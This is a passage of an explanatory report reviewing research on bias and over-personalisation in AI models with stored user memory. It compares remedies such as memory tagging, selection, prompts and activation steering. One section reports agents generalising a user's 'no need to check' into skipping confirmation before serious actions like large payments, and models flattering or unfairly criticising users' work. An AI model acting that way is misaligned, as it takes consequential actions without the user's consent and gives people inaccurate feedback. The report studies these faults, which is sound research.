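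Legal duties to test for bias apply mainly to particular uses. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats recruitment systems as high-risk and requires their developers to examine training data for bias. It lets them process sensitive attributes for this purpose, under strict safeguards, when other data would not be enough. A hiring agent that uses a recruiter's saved history could fall under these rules, while a general assistant that suggests a salary usually would not. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties and letting developers of more systems process sensitive attributes, so auditors should check the current text.

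## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

A developer can remove personal data before storing it, check the stored notes, choose more carefully which notes the model sees, tell the model how to use them, or change the model itself. Early remedies protect every later answer, but the developer has to apply them before knowing what the user will ask. For example, deleting a user's age would help with most salary questions, where it is irrelevant, but would do harm if the user asked about chest pain, where it is essential.

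### Removing gender from the stored data

Gharat and colleagues tested removal in their simulated hiring agent. Experiment 6 repeated Experiments 3 and 4, in which the agent personalises its search and then re-ranks the candidates, but without explicit gender terms in the recruiters' memories or the candidates' biographies. The table shows men's share of attention, in per cent:

| Gender terms | Men selected before: retrieved | Re-ranked | Women selected before: retrieved | Re-ranked |
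|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept (Experiments 3 and 4) | 61 | 68 | 37 | 30 |
| Removed (Experiment 6) | 55 | 56 | 39 | 40 |

Re-ranking moved each list seven points towards the recruiter's earlier choices when the terms were left in. When they were removed, it raised men's share by one point for both groups of recruiters. The groups still differed by 16 points, but the professions they were hiring for may explain most of that gap, since the gap was 22 points when the agent used no memory.

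The results for merit were less encouraging, as re-ranking still increased unfairness to more relevant candidates of the less favoured gender in 57% of cases, compared with 77% in Experiment 5. The researchers attributed the remaining unfairness to proxies for gender, such as the words "actress", "waitress" and "husband", which stayed in the data.

It is unclear how much the proxies matter. Re-ranking that took no account of gender could also, by chance, increase this unfairness in about half of cases. The comparison with Experiment 5 is confounded too, because in that experiment the agent also had the gender attribute when it wrote its query.

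Removing such terms is also harder in a general assistant, because conversations are often about them. If a user wants advice about her marriage, the assistant has to use the fact that she has a husband. Users can delete notes themselves, but copies of the information often remain in old chats or connected apps.

### Notes that are too general

A note that is harmless in itself can still cause harm. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents minor chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the simulated user told it to stop asking, and the agent then wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers rated 599 of these notes on a five-level scale of permissiveness, and 93% permitted more than the user had. For example, "go ahead, no need to check with me" became a rule not to ask before taking any action.

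The agents later faced simulated tasks with serious consequences, such as a large payment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in 35% to 81% of runs when they had the notes, but almost never without the notes. When they had the original conversation instead of a note, they skipped the check in 10% to 60% of runs. Storing conversations instead of notes therefore helps, but a model can also draw too broad a rule from a conversation.

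Notes also affected how models judged people's work. Some simulated users asked for kindness after losing, for example, a job or a pet. With notes from those conversations, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the weaker of two poems in 55% of pairs when told that the user had written it, up from 21% without memory. Other users complained that soft feedback had missed their mistakes. With notes from those conversations, Opus 4.7 criticised non-existent flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Dana, the bookkeeper, could get worse feedback for months because the model's notes recorded how she felt in April.

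All these notes would pass a check for prejudice. Reading them more carefully might not help much either, because the breadth ratings did not consistently predict how often a note led to unsafe actions. A developer also has to test what the model does with the notes. Recording the circumstances, as in "asked for kindness after losing her job in April", might help, but the results with full conversations suggest that models would sometimes still apply such a note too widely.

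### Tagging prejudiced memories

Ma and colleagues tested a check for prejudice in which a separate auditor model reads each memory and, if it appears biased, attaches a warning that names the kind of bias and the group it favours. The main model then receives both the memory and the warning. The auditor keeps no memory of the user, so earlier remarks can't gradually influence its judgement.

They tested this on the simulated users whose requests often contained prejudiced remarks. The table shows how much the average dispersion between groups' scores rose by turn 80, with no auditor, a weak one (Llama 3.2 3B) and a capable one (DeepSeek-V3.1):

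| Main model | Memory system | No auditor | Weak auditor | Capable auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Mem0 | +5.65 | +6.25 | +2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | LangMem | +2.31 | +1.85 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Letta | +1.72 | +1.75 | +0.98 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Mem0 | +0.72 | +0.50 | +0.35 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | LangMem | +2.43 | +2.55 | +1.10 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Letta | +0.23 | +0.21 | +0.12 |

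The capable auditor reduced the growth in bias by 43% to 55%, but the weak one made it worse in three of the six combinations. A developer therefore can't save money by using a very small model as the auditor.

These percentages apply only to the growth in bias. DeepSeek's average dispersion was already about 7.2 before the first prejudiced remark. With Mem0, the total at turn 80 therefore fell by roughly a quarter, from about 12.9 to 9.8. When users expressed only one kind of prejudice, tagging helped in 72.6% of the combinations tested.

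The warnings can also introduce a new slant. In one example, the auditor flags a memory that claims people learn more slowly as they age, and adds the guideline "Treat experience as a counter-weight to speed." That guideline tells the model to give older people credit for experience, which goes further than telling it to ignore the stereotype.

According to the paper's abstract, this check tags memories before they are stored, but in the description of the method, the auditor inspects them after retrieval. Tagging before storage needs only one check per memory, and the user could see the warning in their settings. Tagging at retrieval slows down each personalised answer but could take the current request into account. A developer copying the method would have to test both.

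### Choosing which memories to use

Many irrelevant memories are true and unprejudiced, and the remedy for these is better selection. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, built a test called RPEval, in which each request comes with one or more of the user's stored preferences. The correct treatment of a preference is one of three:

- **Ignore:** the preference should not affect the answer.
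- **Support:** the answer should combine suggestions based on the preference with general ones.
- **Dominate:** the preference should shape the whole answer.

For example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm might ask for music to help them sleep. A search for related memories will probably find this preference, because the request is also about music, but the assistant should ignore it.

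When a single preference should have been ignored, people ignored it 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%, although the models had been instructed to consider whether the preference applied. With several preferences, people judged all of them correctly for 73% of requests, while no model did so for more than 6%.

Feng and colleagues also propose a remedy, RP-Reasoner, which works out what the user probably wants before it answers. It is based on Bayes' rule:

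$$P(i\mid q,m)\propto P(q\mid i,m)\times P(i\mid m)$$

Here $i$ is a possible intention, $q$ is the request and $m$ is the memory. The first term on the right is the chance that a user with that intention would have worded the request this way. The second is how likely the intention is, given the memory alone. Language models can't calculate these probabilities reliably, so RP-Reasoner has the model rank the possible intentions on each term, then picks the one with the lowest sum of ranks.

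Suppose Dana asks for "a week away with my sister", and her only note about travel concerns a free day out in May. The ranks might be:

| What Dana might want | Rank from her wording | Rank from memory | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary holiday | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| An ordinary holiday, with some cheap options | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The cheapest possible trip | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The cheapest trip ranks last on wording because Dana would probably have said so if she had wanted it. The method chooses the middle option, which is better than sending her somewhere free. The old note still has some influence, because the ranking from memory is based on the notes as if they described her fairly. RP-Reasoner can therefore limit the damage from one-sided data without detecting that they are one-sided.

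On RPEval requests with several preferences, it treated 52% of the preferences correctly, up from 40% with an ordinary prompt. It got every preference right for 24% of requests, compared with 7% for the best of the simpler methods. The other 76% of its answers misused or wrongly ignored at least one preference.

Feng and colleagues report that RP-Reasoner resolved about 80% of the failures collected from a large commercial assistant. However, an ordinary prompt already got every preference right in 48% of those cases, and RP-Reasoner raised this to 73%. The method's extra reasoning before each answer also makes answers slower and more expensive.

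One way to select memories with less computation is to include only those whose embeddings are similar enough to the request's. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven models in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. It reduced cross-domain leakage, where a memory from one part of a user's life affects an answer about another, from 56.2% of cases to 24.4%. But the rate at which models failed to use helpful memories rose from 23.3% to 71.3%, which would defeat the purpose of memory for most users.

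Hannoon and colleagues had more success when they kept every memory and grouped them under headings such as health, employment and finance. When the system could also add its own headings, leakage fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points, and failure to use helpful memories fell slightly, to 20.7%. This adds little overhead because it changes only the layout of the model's input. But it barely changed how often stored beliefs made the models agree with users, which stayed near 95% on a test designed to provoke such agreement. It also wouldn't help with Dana's salary question, because her notes about looking for work belong under employment.

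### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to disregard stereotypes, rely only on qualifications and facts, and not let age, race, gender, religion or appearance influence its output. Ma and colleagues tested this with LangMem and found that it reduced the growth in bias by only 4% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 15% for Claude Haiku 3. The capable auditor reduced it by about 55% for both.

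One reason is overcompensation. The researchers found that the repeated warnings often led the model to favour marginalised groups, which also creates a gap between the groups' scores. Suppose two equally qualified groups should both score 70, but stored prejudice has lowered one group's score to 64. If the warnings raise that score to 76, the gap is still six points but now favours that group.

Some instructions restrict memory instead. *PersistBench* (2026), the test that Hannoon and colleagues used, includes a prompt that tells the model to ignore all memories unless a correct answer strictly requires one, and not to personalise unless the user explicitly requests it. This would protect Dana's salary question, but a user who likes short answers might have to ask for them every time. Combining such prompts with grouped memories gave small further reductions in leakage.

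Weaker reminders can make models worse at applying preferences. Feng and colleagues found that reminding the model to judge whether each preference applied lowered the share of preferences it treated correctly from 55% to 24% on cases the commercial assistant had failed. The reminder made almost no difference on RPEval itself.

### Making the model reflect first

Wang and colleagues tried a two-step version in PRISK, their test of irrelevant details, narrowing and slant. The model first considers whether it really needs the user's profile and memories to answer the question, and only then answers. These are the scores for models that had both a profile and retrieved memories, where higher is better:

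| Model | Avoiding irrelevant details: before | After | Useful-item recall: no data | Before | After | Balance: no data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.5 | 100 | 86.5 | 39.1 | 45.4 | 99.5 | 20.3 | 48.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 | 91.0 | 83.0 | 30.6 | 38.9 | 52.1 | 0.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 51.7 | 96.5 | 84.1 | 36.6 | 42.1 | 99.8 | 24.1 | 56.0 |
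| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.1 | 85.5 | 77.8 | 46.9 | 53.1 | 99.8 | 14.9 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.5 | 81.0 | 71.3 | 22.1 | 36.3 | 55.1 | 0.4 | 21.0 |

Reflection nearly eliminated irrelevant details in three of the five models. It helped much less with preference narrowing, restoring only 12% to 29% of the useful options that the models had stopped mentioning. Its effect on slanted answers varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 regained most of the score it had lost when given user data, although its score without that data was already low. Gemini 2.5 Flash regained less than a quarter of its loss.

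Wang and colleagues conclude that personalisation changes which answers a model considers, as well as which details it mentions. A simpler reason may also be that the profile is relevant when a user asks how to earn extra income, so a model that reflects on whether to use it will correctly decide to do so and then leave out the same options. The model might do better if it listed the options without the profile and then used the profile only to order them, but the researchers did not test this.

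The test also didn't measure whether reflection made the models ignore details they should have used. A developer should check this before adopting reflection, because a remedy can easily suppress useful memories along with harmful ones, as the similarity filter did.

### Changing the signal inside the model

Instructions have little hold over cues that a model responds to without mentioning them. A developer with access to the model's activations can change those directly. Neplenbroek and colleagues did this in conversations where the user had stated a group but then discussed topics stereotypically associated with another. They took the probe's weights for the stated group, $w_c$, multiplied them by a factor $N$ and added the result to the activations $h$:

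$$h' = h + N w_c$$

This worked well in all three small models tested. In more than 77% of conversations, the models treated the user's stated group as the most likely one by the end, and for many groups they did so in every conversation.

However, the method corrects the model's picture of the user by making group membership more prominent. The models mentioned the stated group more often in their answers, which someone who has said only once that he is a man may not want. When $N$ was too large, the answers contained nothing but the group's name.

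The method mostly failed for users who had not stated a group, which is the more common situation. When the researchers pushed the activations towards "no information", the answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

Yan and colleagues removed the signal instead. They averaged the differences in activations between dialogues with a cue and matching neutral ones, which gave a direction $v$ for each attribute, such as race. While the model was writing its film recommendations, they subtracted that direction from its activations:

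$$h' = h - \alpha\,(v\cdot h)\,v$$

The term $v\cdot h$ measures how much of the signal is present. With $\alpha=1$, the formula removes the signal exactly. Most of the reported results use $\alpha=5$, which reverses the signal, so 3 becomes −12.

At that strength, the share of films associated with the cued race fell by 9 to 13 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, or about half a film in a list of five. A random direction made almost no difference. The effect on the films' plot descriptions was up to 9.2 times that of an instruction to ignore demographics, but both effects were small (0.055 and 0.006), and the ratio is high mainly because the instruction did so little. In Mistral-7B, the instruction sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped.

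General ability declined only slightly. Accuracy on a broad knowledge exam fell by at most 2.8 points with $\alpha=5$ and changed by at most 0.6 points with exact removal.

The larger drawback is that removing one attribute can also change others. Across 18 combinations of a model, a pair of cues and a target attribute, recommendations of films associated with the target fell significantly in only seven, and the other attribute stayed the same in only three of those. Removing gender from Mistral-7B didn't affect race, but in Qwen3-8B, recommendations of films associated with race and age fell together. If the user is a child, removing age could also remove sensible caution about which films to suggest.

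Yan and colleagues describe their method as a way to diagnose the problem, not as a remedy ready for use. They tested it only on film recommendations in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Users and outside auditors can't apply it to a commercial assistant, and someone with access to the model could reverse it to strengthen a stereotype.

### Do people prefer answers that use memory?

All these remedies limit personalisation in some way, so their cost depends partly on how much users value it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which 87 people compared answers to requests from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, one with nine of the person's memories and one with none. The table shows which answer people preferred, in per cent:

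| Instructions or model | With memory | Without memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memory only if it clearly improves the answer | 43.3 | 40.6 | 16.1 |
| Use memory where relevant (all models) | 38.7 | 41.9 | 19.4 |
| Use memory whenever possible | 34.6 | 49.3 | 16.2 |
| Use memory where relevant: GPT-5.2 | 44.1 | 34.9 | 21.1 |
| Use memory where relevant: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7 | 59.5 | 9.8 |
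| Use memory where relevant: Claude Opus 5 | 48.1 | 36.5 | 15.4 |

With ordinary instructions, people on average preferred the answer with memory slightly less often than the one without it. Memory made answers more popular for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 but much less popular for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers showed people only the pairs in which memory had changed the answer most, so the figures don't describe everyday use. Still, they suggest that users would lose less from restricting memory than you would expect from its prominence in these products.

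Developers who rely on automatic scores could easily miss that people often prefer answers written without memory. In the comparisons where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. A model judge chose it 67% of the time, and an existing reward model with access to the memories chose it 81% of the time. Training an assistant on such scores would push it to use memory more than people want.

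The researchers trained a new reward model on people's choices, and it predicted clear preferences with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for the model judge. It gave the most weight to more headings and greater length, so part of what it learned is unrelated to memory. Nobody has yet used it to train an assistant. Other changes to training, such as PAFO, address a different fault by making reward models more accurate for users with uncommon preferences.

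Popularity is also a poor guide to fairness, since people may like a slanted answer and can't miss suggestions they never saw.

The hiring agent has a similar problem, because Gharat and colleagues measured the benefit of personalisation against past shortlists that were skewed by gender. Similarity to those shortlists rose from 0.41 to 0.52, but personalised search alone raised it to 0.50.

Even if the whole increase in similarity were a real benefit, re-ranking contributed only 0.02 of it, and it moved candidates up or down the list by gender. A developer could drop that step with little loss to the recruiter. The personalised search is harder to give up because it provided most of the gain, although the agent could mention gender in its queries.

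The table compares the remedies by the stage at which they act:

| Remedy | Stage | Best evidence | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove explicit gender terms | Stored data | Re-ranking increased unfairness in 57% of cases instead of 77% (Gharat and colleagues) | Words such as "actress" still reveal gender |
| Keep conversations instead of notes | Writing | Unsafe actions in 10–60% of runs instead of 35–81% (Liang and colleagues) | Models also generalise too far from conversations |
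| Tag prejudiced memories | Writing or retrieval | 43–55% less growth in bias (Ma and colleagues) | Needs a capable auditor and leaves the model's original bias |
| Filter memories by similarity | Retrieval | Leakage fell from 56.2% to 24.4% (Hannoon and colleagues) | Models failed to use helpful memories in 71.3% of cases |
| Group memories by subject | Layout of the input | Leakage fell by 8.8 points (Hannoon and colleagues) | Almost no effect on agreement with users' stored beliefs |
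| Infer what the user wants (RP-Reasoner) | Before answering | Every preference treated correctly for 24% of requests instead of 7% (Feng and colleagues) | Three quarters of requests still go wrong, and one-sided notes keep some influence |
| Fixed fairness instruction | Prompt | 4–15% less growth in bias with LangMem (Ma and colleagues) | Overcompensation |
| Reflect before answering | Prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 15.6 to 91.0 (Wang and colleagues) | Most preference narrowing, and much of the slant |
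| Steer towards the stated group | Inside the model | Stated group most likely in over 77% of conversations (Neplenbroek and colleagues) | Mostly fails if the user has stated no group |
| Remove the cue's signal | Inside the model | Films associated with the cued race fell by 9–13 points in Qwen3-8B (Yan and colleagues) | Often has no significant effect, or changes other attributes too |
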